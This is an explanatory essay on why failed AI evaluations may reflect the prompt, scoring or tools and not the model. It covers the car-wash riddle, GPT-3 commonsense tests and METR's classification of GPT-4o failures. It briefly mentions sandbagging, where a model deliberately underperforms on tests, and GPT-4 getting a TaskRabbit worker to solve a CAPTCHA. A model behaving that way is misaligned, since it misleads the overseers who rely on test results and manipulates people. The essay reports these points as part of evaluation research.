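# Blaming the prompt or the model when an AI evaluation fails

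## Why a failed test does not show where the fault lies

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks and score what it produces. Most systems tested today are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond to a written prompt with more text. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to look for dangerous abilities, and customers use the scores to decide what to buy. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested, but it may also mean that the testers phrased the task badly, withheld a tool the model needed, or marked a right answer wrong.

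If clumsy testing misses a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, someone more skilled may find it after release. Testers can just as easily overestimate how well a system will work for ordinary users, when experts get good answers in the laboratory and ordinary users then get much worse ones.

In a riddle from the social network Mastodon, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and has to choose whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put this riddle to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, twenty times under each of six prompts. Given only the question, the model never recommended driving, and telling it that it was an expert adviser changed nothing. When the prompt told it to write out the situation, the task, the action and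 the result in that order, it got 17 of 20 right, though that instruction contained no facts about the car. Another prompt left out the instruction but supplied facts (the car was a Honda Civic, parked in the driveway, with its owner at home), and the model got only 6 of 20 right. With the four-step form, the "task" line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and about getting the person there in the three failures.

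There is still a fair case for blaming the model, because people can see that the car must come along without a four-step form, and the failure occurs across different wordings. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the final answer. Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability on all six phrasings of the riddle, and across this and two similar scenarios those six got 9 of 108 prompts right. The short distance seems to mislead them, an explanation that *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) also gives. But comparing the probabilities of final answers leaves out the written steps that led Claude to the right answer in Jo's runs. The two findings are compatible, since the models' default answer is wrong, but at least one of them usually reaches the right one when a prompt makes it write down the goal first.

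A failed run can have at least six causes, and the model is only one of them. Even a failure that comes from the model can be partly due to chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random and the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

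The prompt comes next, and tiny changes to it can matter. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with large sets of reworded instructions. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" cut the average performance of one small model by 28% and raised that of its larger sibling by 46%. (These are old models, and the figures say little about the size of the effect in current ones.)

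Tools are a third cause. A model may need a program interpreter to count reliably, or a command line to check whether its code runs. It gets these through a scaffold (or harness), the software that sends it prompts, runs its tools and controls when it stops. Testers also set a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write during a task, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so a tight budget can cut them off partway. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a model can fail a task and then succeed at it simply because it is allowed to write more.

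The fault can also lie in the task or the scoring. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 officially failed because it had found a loophole that the test's designers had not foreseen. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" in each reply. Nearly every sensible reply discusses both, and the program classed such replies as ambiguous, so every prompt scored 0%. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that no prompt helps. Jo rewrote the program to look for recommendations, but also had to strip out the asterisks that Claude puts around words for emphasis, because they broke the matching.

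### Capability and reliability

Elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods, which include prompting the model to plan or split up a task, giving it tools or scaffolds, picking the best of several attempts, and having copies of the model criticise one another. According to the institute, research has found gains comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used for training. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, is another method, but it requires access that chat website users don't have.

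Two quantities now need separate names. Write s(m) for the share of attempts at a task that succeed when someone uses the elicitation method m. Let M(B) be the set of all methods that a user with budget B could apply, where the budget covers skill, time and access as well as money and computing. Then:

capability at budget B = the largest s(m) over all methods m in M(B)

Reliability ignores the best method and looks at what people do. If w(p) is the share of real uses in which people write the prompt p, then:

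reliability = the sum of w(p) × s(p) over all prompts p

Any real test tries only a few of the methods in M(B). The best result among a few methods cannot beat the best result among all of them, so (luck in a small sample aside) the test gives a lower bound on the model's capability but no upper bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. With a new scaffold built by another team, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

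A test of a few prompts shows even less about reliability. Suppose the tested prompts make up a fifth of real use and succeed half the time. They contribute 10 percentage points to the overall success rate. The other four fifths could contribute anything from 0 to 80, so reliability lies between 10% and 90%. Testers also seldom know what share of real use their prompts make up.

An invented example with three prompts shows how far apart the two quantities can lie.

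| Prompt | Success rate | Share of uses | Contribution to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 14 points |
| B | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| C | 80% | 10% | 8 points |

Capability is 80% for anyone who can put in enough effort to find prompt C but nothing better. Reliability is 14 + 10 + 8, or 32%. A tester who tries only prompt B will report 50%, which is 30 points too low for an official worried about what a determined user could do and 18 points too high for somebody deciding whether to depend on the system. The 30 points are the elicitation gap, the difference between the performance a test measured and the best performance reachable with a stated amount of elicitation effort.

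Choosing a different prompt does not fix this. Prompt C gets capability right but overstates reliability by 48 points, while prompt A, the one most people write, understates both. A larger budget raises capability but does not change everyone else's experience. A user who can check the answers, for example by running a program, and who makes two independent attempts with prompt C will succeed at least once 96% of the time.

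Instructions that work in isolation can fail inside a working product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) retested the car wash riddle on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The four-step instruction on its own scored 100 out of 100. Inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a coaching product for job interviews, the same four steps scored 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. That prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, including "Lead with specifics", which pushed the model to state its answer before reasoning. One reply recommended walking, then went through the four steps correctly, including the point that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo had earlier cited the high laboratory scores as support for the product's design, but withdrew that claim. The study tested one riddle on one model with extended reasoning switched off, so the scores may not generalize.

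Which quantity to measure depends on who will use the result. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the score on the best prompt for a developer who is building one product and can choose its wording, and measures of robustness across wordings for those who develop the models. The choice can change how models rank. On one benchmark, models built on LLaMA matched those built on T5 at their best prompts but scored lower on average. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) offers a statistical method that estimates the whole spread of scores over a hundred or more prompts from a limited number of runs, which makes the average practical to estimate. But researchers chose those prompts, and only data on real use can show how much weight each should have in the average.

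Not everyone uses the words this way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline. By that standard, the model in the table might lack a capability even though one user in ten sees it use that capability most of the time. People who accept all the same results can therefore disagree about whether the model "can do it".

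### What "can" means

Cognitive scientists met this problem long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Native speakers who slip and say "I swimmed yesterday" still know the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that comparisons of people and machines need the same distinction, and took the method from research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. Yet when experimenters show them a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. They do know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this when they handle toys.

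Millière and Rathkopf define competence for machines, without appealing to knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely to question successes, and are slow to suspect that a model failed a test despite having the competence. In one of their examples, experimenters test grammar by asking a model which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and having it reply 1 or 2. They can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, because stating a judgment about grammar is an extra demand on top of tracking it.

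A model can have the competence a test is meant to measure and still fail because of something inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of clock arithmetic but still did badly on new sums because memorised answers interfered. The fault there lies in the model, so asking only whether the prompt or the model is to blame does not distinguish this kind of failure from a lack of competence.

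Other disputes are about which skills count as part of the ability being tested. One group of researchers found that language models matched or beat people at letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). A second group found that the models' scores dropped when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which it does badly without a code interpreter. Giving the model an interpreter would show whether counting was the obstacle, but it would not settle the groups' main disagreement, which is whether something that reasons by analogy should be able to count that far unaided.

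The most careful attempt to define capability is *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024). They first consider the rule that a model can do a task if it succeeds once, but reject it because the model could succeed by luck. A better rule is that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some conditions. They think most people in machine learning have this rule in mind, and it is close to the definition of capability above. They object that a model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" reliably outputs the correct answer, but nobody would call that addition.

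So they add a condition. A model can do a task if there are circumstances in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", and it tries when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. The word implies no will or intention. As a practical check, they propose that the output should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If 23 is replaced with 24 in the honest question, a model that adds will output 58, but under the rigged prompt it will still output 57.

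This also makes sense of models that decline to do things. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries and leaves the ability in place. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, can be read the same way. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because, strictly speaking, it produces a new model, and any later success is the new model's. Harding and Sharadin allow that success after very little extra training is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

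### When the prompt contains the answer

Anyone who wants to defend a model can therefore say that it would succeed with the right prompt. No number of failures can disprove this, because there is always another prompt to try. If there is no limit on how much help a prompt can give, the claim is also trivially true, because any model that can copy text can score 100% on any question whose answer someone can type into the prompt.

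The remedy is to decide before the test what help to allow: how many tokens and attempts, which tools, how many hours of work on the prompt, and whether the person writing the prompt may know the answers. Harding and Sharadin want testers to register their check in advance. It catches the crude cases, but they admit that it has limits. For instance, it is hard to say how much testers must reword a question to be sure that the model is not reciting a memorised answer.

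Help also comes in degrees, as Jo's riddle shows. The four-step form mentions no car. The user profile puts the car in the driveway. After a wrong answer Jo also asked the model, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", which all but gives the game away, and 95% of the failures under the bare prompt then came right. Jo concedes that this question is leading. Crediting the model for the first kind of help seems reasonable and for the last kind does not, but even the first would count for more if it had worked on riddles other than this one. (The evaluation group METR had already, in 2024, sorted failures into "spurious" and "real" partly by whether an easy fix works across tasks.)

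With a fixed budget, evidence can weaken the excuse, though it cannot disprove it. If testers with more skill and computing than B allows keep failing, the claim that a user with B would succeed becomes hard to maintain. Barnett and Thiergart would say that a fixed budget does not solve the problem, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found the best method within it. But they accept a version of the argument for misuse by people, where testers have to outdo only the likely attackers. They doubt that testers can outdo a state, and they note that the argument does not hold for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

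One of Firestone's examples concerns chimpanzees, which do not learn to speak even when raised near English speakers. For a while, people could blame their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this failure counted as evidence against the chimpanzee's ability to learn language.

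## GPT-3 and the common-sense questions, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model continued whatever text a user typed, and OpenAI had not trained it to answer questions the way later chatbots do. To get an answer, users had to write the start of a document that the answer would naturally continue, and they soon found that small changes to that text made a large difference. In July, Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer, summed up the lower-bound argument in a slogan: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern explained that when GPT-3 failed, another prompt or setting nearly always worked in the end, so the failure had been Gwern's own. Arram Sabeti, another early user, made the same point in the blog post *GPT-3* (2020).

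Gary Marcus, the founder of Robust.AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that GPT-3 was an important step towards general intelligence. Marcus had already argued that its predecessor, GPT-2, had no idea what it was talking about. A LessWrong user retried his examples on GPT-3 for *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* and found that it handled them well. Marcus and Davis wrote a larger set of examples to test GPT-3. OpenAI would not give them access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the tests in August 2020.

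Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, list 157 runs of about 80 prompts. Most are short stories that break off where common sense should supply the next words. Summers-Stay ran nine of the prompts at one setting only and the rest at two, which differed mainly in temperature. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token. At a temperature T above 0 it picks at random:

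chance of picking a token is proportional to (the token's probability)^(1/T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the software never picks the less likely one at temperature 0, but picks it 36% of the time at 0.7 and 40% at 1. Summers-Stay's first setting was temperature 0. The other, which he preferred for his own work, was temperature 0.7, with a cut-off that excluded the least likely tokens and a penalty for repetition.

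Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every prompt that the game continued sensibly and didn't record how many they had thrown out.

In one of Marcus and Davis's stories, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. The prompt ends with "So you", which GPT-3 at temperature 0 continued with "drink it. You are now dead." In their *MIT Technology Review* article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they explained that such words often follow sentences like these, and that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but had learned nothing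 about juice.

Their other runs give this explanation some support. They had also written versions with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At temperature 0, GPT-3's continuation put the drinker in hospital each time, and they graded all three as successes. But the drinker was harmed whatever the drink contained, so the three passes are weak evidence that GPT-3 had learned anything about poisons. Harding and Sharadin's check, that the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, would have caught this. A defender of GPT-3 could also cite these runs, because a story that specifically mentions that you can't smell your drink sounds like a story about poisoning, and a human writer asked to continue it might well kill the character too.

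Another prompt describes a dining table that is wider than the doorway to the living room, and ends with "you will have to". At temperature 0, GPT-3 removed the door and sawed the door in half. At the other setting it took the table apart, which Marcus and Davis accepted. Given a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 passed at temperature 0, but at the other setting it changed the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The magazine article included both failures among the six it printed as illustrations. Only readers who followed the link to the full list could find out that GPT-3 had passed each prompt at one of the two settings.

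Summers-Stay ran 21 prompts about physical reasoning at two settings. On eight of them, GPT-3 succeeded at one setting and failed at the other. With a single run at each setting, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the settings and how much from luck.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3's grasp of the world was often so far off that "you can never really trust what it says". They anticipated the reply that the prompt was at fault. They reported that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when the prompt first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and then offered "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture" as options. But they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

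That is a good argument about reliability, and it is compatible with Gwern's slogan, which is about capability. But they also made the stronger claim that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. Failures on questions that were each tried with only one prompt cannot establish that. The multiple-choice success doesn't establish the opposite either, since a guess between two options is right half the time. Running the bleach story in the same format would have been more informative, because a model that could distinguish the two cases should have switched its answer.

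### The replies

Critics first objected to how the prompts were selected. Marcus and Davis kept only prompts on which AI Dungeon did badly, so GPT-3 would have failed all 157 runs if it had behaved exactly like the game. It passed 45% of them, which means the software around the model, or the game's version of the model, made a large difference. Nobody can say how many prompts Marcus and Davis discarded for each one they kept. Each failure is still real, but the failure rate does not measure how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use.

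The format and the grading also drew complaints. In one story, a diner has no spoon and tries to drink soup with eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, although the story's premise is also unrealistic. In another, a sack of potatoes lies on top of the flour that you need. GPT-3's continuation correctly moved the potatoes but added that someone had stolen the butter, and it failed for this non sequitur. The first part would have passed as an answer to "What do you have to do to get the flour?"

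A question-and-answer format removes some of this ambiguity. When the text is laid out as a quiz and ends with "A:", the most likely continuation is an answer. In one of Marcus and Davis's prompts, a narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis called this evading the question. It isn't an answer, but it is a passable next line for a rambling narrator.

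In the LessWrong discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, Gwern also complained about sampling, pointing out that temperature 0 can give the same wrong answer every time to a question that GPT-3 would nearly always get right with ranking. Ranking means generating several continuations at random and keeping the one the model gives the highest overall probability. It can help because picking the most likely word at every step, as temperature 0 does, doesn't always produce the most likely whole answer.

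Drawing more samples helps too. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer with probability 40% and a particular wrong one with probability 60%. At temperature 0 it fails every time. Five independent samples at temperature 1 will include the right answer at least once 92% of the time, but someone still has to recognise which answer is right.

Another participant replied that a model with ranking is a different algorithm from a model without it, so different results are no surprise. The discussion had begun with a worry about selection in the other direction, that enthusiasts retried until they got a good reply, trimmed off the bad ending and posted only the transcripts that impressed them. Temperature 0 does not seem to have caused GPT-3's failures in Marcus and Davis's tests. On six of the eight physical prompts where results differed between settings, GPT-3 passed only at temperature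 0.

### Testing the fix on new questions

Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the magazine article and ran them on the current version of the model. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only old failures can find improvement but never deterioration. They reran 80 prompts from the whole set, once each, at temperature 0.7. GPT-3 succeeded on 40, failed on 32 and gave flawed answers to 8. One of the new failures was an arithmetic problem about frogs on a log that GPT-3 had got right in 2020.

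By their strict grading, the success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few prompts, but they thought the errors had become subtler and less absurd. Their rerun also shows that a grade can depend on which sample the model happens to produce. On the grape juice story, Alexander got an answer that they considered clearly correct, while theirs said the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, which they graded as flawed.

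Retesting published prompts can also mislead because the developer may have patched the answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, described a question to which GPT-3 had once given a different absurd answer on each attempt but now gave the same sensible answer every time. The post raised the suspicion that OpenAI had patched GPT-3's answers to published questions. If so, passing one of them would not show how GPT-3 handled any other question, and testing that would require new questions.

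Davis's next experiment used fresh questions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was hollow because it gave straight answers to nonsense questions. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a LessWrong user called rictic offered a prompt that seemed to fix this. Rictic instructed GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense, and to answer normally if it was about something that had really happened. GPT-3 could then often tell the two apart.

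Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. The two explanations predict the same replies to most questions, but not to questions that are odd and still make sense, so he wrote some of those. One was whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets). If GPT-3 recognised nonsense, it should try to answer, and if it was reacting to oddity, it should reply "yo be real".

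He also fixed a flaw in the original prompt. People may say "be real" to a sensible question when they couldn't possibly know the answer, so he gave GPT-3 a third option, "I don't know", and added an example of each kind of reply. He then reported all 25 questions he ran with this prompt.

| GPT-3's reply | Questions | How good the replies were |
|---|---|---|
| "Yo be real" | 4 | 3 of the 4 questions made sense |
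| "I don't know" | 14 | Davis thought more than half were answerable from general knowledge |
| An answer | 7 | 5 right, 2 wrong |

GPT-3 identified only one truly nonsensical question, which asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but it could not answer whether Homer quotes the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. GPT-3 again answered "yo be real" to those that had drawn that reply before, but it now gave wrong answers to those that had drawn "I don't know."

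Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to sort the three kinds of question better than chance but not reliably. He was right not to claim more, because he had tested only one model on 25 questions chosen to be awkward. His experiment's design is a good example for later disputes because he took a fix that someone else had proposed, named a simpler explanation for its success, and wrote new questions for which the two explanations predicted different results.

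Readers of rictic's post ran similar checks. One found that GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. Gwern reran that reader's questions and got several different sets of names and a "yo be real". With ranking over 20 samples, GPT-3 mostly answered that there was no record when asked about things nobody could know, but it no longer gave an answer on whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla. Gwern blamed the reader's sampling and held that "the capability is there". That is a fair reading for a user with access to ranking, but it didn't help someone using the default settings, and the names GPT-3 gave for Harding's ancestors were apparently wrong with or without ranking.

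Another commenter defended Hofstadter by arguing that the prompt helped GPT-3 identify the nonsense questions. People seldom ask nonsense questions, so a system normally needs strong evidence to classify one as nonsense. Once it has been told that some questions will be nonsense, weak clues are enough, such as words from unrelated subjects in the same sentence. Later in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a reader reported that it handled all of Hofstadter's questions without the special prompt. The objection therefore didn't apply to ChatGPT, though this result didn't settle what GPT-3 had been able to do.

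Davis found that an instruction to watch for nonsense can also do harm. For Davis (2022), *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, he told GPT-3 to notice illogical questions and explain what was wrong with them, then asked for advice about growing delphiniums. GPT-3 called the request illogical. He also added the popular phrase "Let's think step by step" to a question about when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, and GPT-3 worked out that it would take nine months. When he asked *whether* a dead cow would ever be alive again, it said no. (Davis says that he picked these examples partly for their failures.)

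### How much wording matters

Anecdotes like these cannot show how often a change of wording matters. Sclar and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this by varying only the layout of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, which does not affect what a question means (*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest gap was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4. The 76-point figure became famous, though the median is a better guide to what a tester would typically have seen. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the problem.

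Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether the models or the scoring caused such gaps. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the same tasks in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options rather than checking its written reply. A model that would have started its reply with a sentence instead of a letter can score badly this way even if it would have answered correctly. The second method used another language model as a judge, giving it the question, the correct answer and the first model's reply to determine whether the reply matched the correct answer.

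On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the traditional method gave Gemma-2 accuracies from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark, where the traditional program already recognised equivalent expressions, it was about as stable as the judge. This supports the explanation that rigid matching caused the instability, rather than automatic scoring in general. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found a similar mechanism in 140,000 outputs from four models, where differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether the scoring program could extract an answer.

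Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artifact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence is strong for average scores but weaker for single questions. They had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. The average score can stay the same even when different templates lead the model to get different questions right. This matters much more to someone with one question to ask than to someone comparing models.

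The templates were also clean. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on messier prompts, with changes including typing errors, stray spaces and added personas. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the changed prompt was missing nothing crucial for answering the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the clean prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

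| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Characters added at the ends | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For most models, paraphrasing made almost no difference, consistent with what Hua and colleagues found. Typing errors lowered every model's score by several points, and the large commercial models did little better on them than the small open ones. Even one kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

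The figures may overstate what users of the best systems would see. Romanou and colleagues asked for only the letter of the answer and ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as it allows, so the models had little chance to work out what a garbled word meant. They also ran each item only once, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt is chance. Both commercial models date from 2025, and stronger ones may cope better.

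*Brittlebench* measures the effect of worse prompts. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes that testers publish the usual score together with the worst and best accuracy over many checked rewordings. This range would help readers see when two models are too close to rank.

Wording can also change what a test measures. Testers measure how much a model gains from step-by-step reasoning by comparing its score with reasoning to its score when it gives a bare answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared two ways of getting bare answers from 29 models, asking for them and forcing them. On a set of school mathematics problems, the models scored 7 to 18 points higher when asked than when forced, depending on which of four wordings the request used. As the title suggests, a model asked for a bare answer may reason anyway. Changing the wording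 of the request reversed which model gained more in 13% of model pairs on those problems and in 9% on a harder set.

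## How METR sorted GPT-4o's failures

Testers can try a dozen wordings of a multiple-choice question on a model within minutes. That is much harder with an agent, a model whose scaffold lets it work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. One attempt can take hours and go wrong at any step. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, suggested reading the record of each failed attempt and classifying the failure.

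METR published guidelines for doing this in March 2024. It wanted a score that reflects what people could get out of a model with a moderate amount of further work, without making testers do all of that work first. METR considers the model's performance on the day of the test a poor guide to risk, because someone might steal the model and fine-tune it, and because users will try approaches that the testers never thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability. This is harder to do when testers are trying to raise the score.

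### From practice tasks to a score

Testers begin with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, and putting it in the best scaffold they have. The model must at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see what its commands do. It also needs a way to handle tasks too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. METR adds that a new model should not be noticeably worse at these basics than the previous generation. If it is, the testers probably need to do more elicitation.

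They then split the tasks into practice tasks and held-out tasks (a "dev set" and a "test set" in machine learning). They run the agent on the practice tasks, look for the most important causes of failure, try to remove them by improving the scaffold or training the model further, and run it again. They may stop once they have fixed every failure that is easy to fix and dealt with the other major types. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important causes is enough. Finally, they score the agent on the held-out tasks.

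Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explained the reason for the split in a July 2024 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. If a prompt makes a model do well on a wide range of tasks, it is fair to credit the model, because anyone could use that prompt all the time, but help aimed at one task is different. Filan brought up a well-known test in which GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA after the testers hinted that the worker might be useful. Barnes replied that the testers had only been "messing around", and that a rigorous test would do all its elicitation on practice tasks. A prompt that testers finish before they start the held-out tasks is unlikely to contain their answers. Barnes also wanted the held-out tasks to differ from the practice tasks about as much as the real world differs from the held-out tasks, so that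 the test shows whether the improvements carry over.

METR puts the remaining failures into three classes.

| Class | Definition | Example | Treatment on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Has an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Repair it or count the run as a pass |
| Real | Has no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |
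| Tradeoff | Has an easy fix for this task that may cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair it, or try a general fix on the practice tasks and count what remains as a failure |

METR always counts bugs as spurious failures, including bugs in the scoring. A model's habits are harder to classify, and METR offers three signs that a failure of this kind is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot and correct the mistake, GPT-4 can learn to identify examples of it accurately, and it keeps happening, mostly in the same direction. For example, an agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a spurious problem, because one sentence in the prompt could correct it. If an agent's estimates of how many tokens an approach will take are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, no such sentence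 exists, and METR calls the failure real.

Similarly, METR counts a failure as spurious when the model doesn't know today's date, since testers can add the date to every prompt. If the model lacks a hint that only one task requires, the failure is real. When a browsing tool fails to display part of one website, METR classes the failure as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because writing special code for each awkward site would fit the agent to the test.

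When a spurious failure turns up on a held-out task, testers can fix the cause and run the task again, correct the mistake by hand and let the agent continue, or count the run as a pass. METR allows all three, but they can produce quite different scores. An agent that continues after a correction may still fail later, while counting the run as a pass assumes it would have succeeded. METR corrected GPT-4's mistakes partly to find out whether they were the only obstacle. They usually weren't, and Barnes told Filan that after a correction the model did "fall over in some other way".

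Barnes also described a case in which METR correctly predicted that a failure was fixable. An early version of GPT-4 often referred to text that wasn't in front of it. METR guessed that the model had learned this from web pages that had lost their images, and that a little training would remove it, so the testers corrected it by hand. By 2024 newer models had mostly stopped doing it.

An outside reviewer can then read the records of the held-out runs to check that every failed run has an explanation and that the testers had an acceptable reason for not fixing the failure, such as having tried and failed to fix it on the practice tasks. The testers' choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score. If they lower it a lot, METR treats that as evidence that somebody is gaming the evaluation.

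Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team would find a way after trying a hundred strategies. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve the performance.

METR said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by these rules, or confirmed by experiment that the classes are natural clusters or behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR also warns on its *Resources* page that the procedure takes a lot of labour and can be wrong in either direction. Treating real failures as spurious makes the model look too capable, and the opposite mistake makes it look too weak.

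### 152 failed runs

In 2024 METR tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 77 tasks in 30 families. The easiest family had simple questions that people could answer in about a minute with access to Wikipedia, while training a program to recognise monkey species from sound recordings took people nearly 16 hours. The scaffold was basic and gave GPT-4o a command line, Python and a way to submit answers. METR ran each task ten times and found that GPT-4o did about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, with a wide margin of error.

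Trained annotators read 152 of the failed runs and picked out the most important mistake in each. METR then classified those mistakes as follows.

| Class | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 78 | 51% |
| Real | 68 | 45% |
| Tradeoff | 6 | 4% |

(One passage of the report gives 5% for the tradeoffs, but 6 of 152 is 3.9%.)

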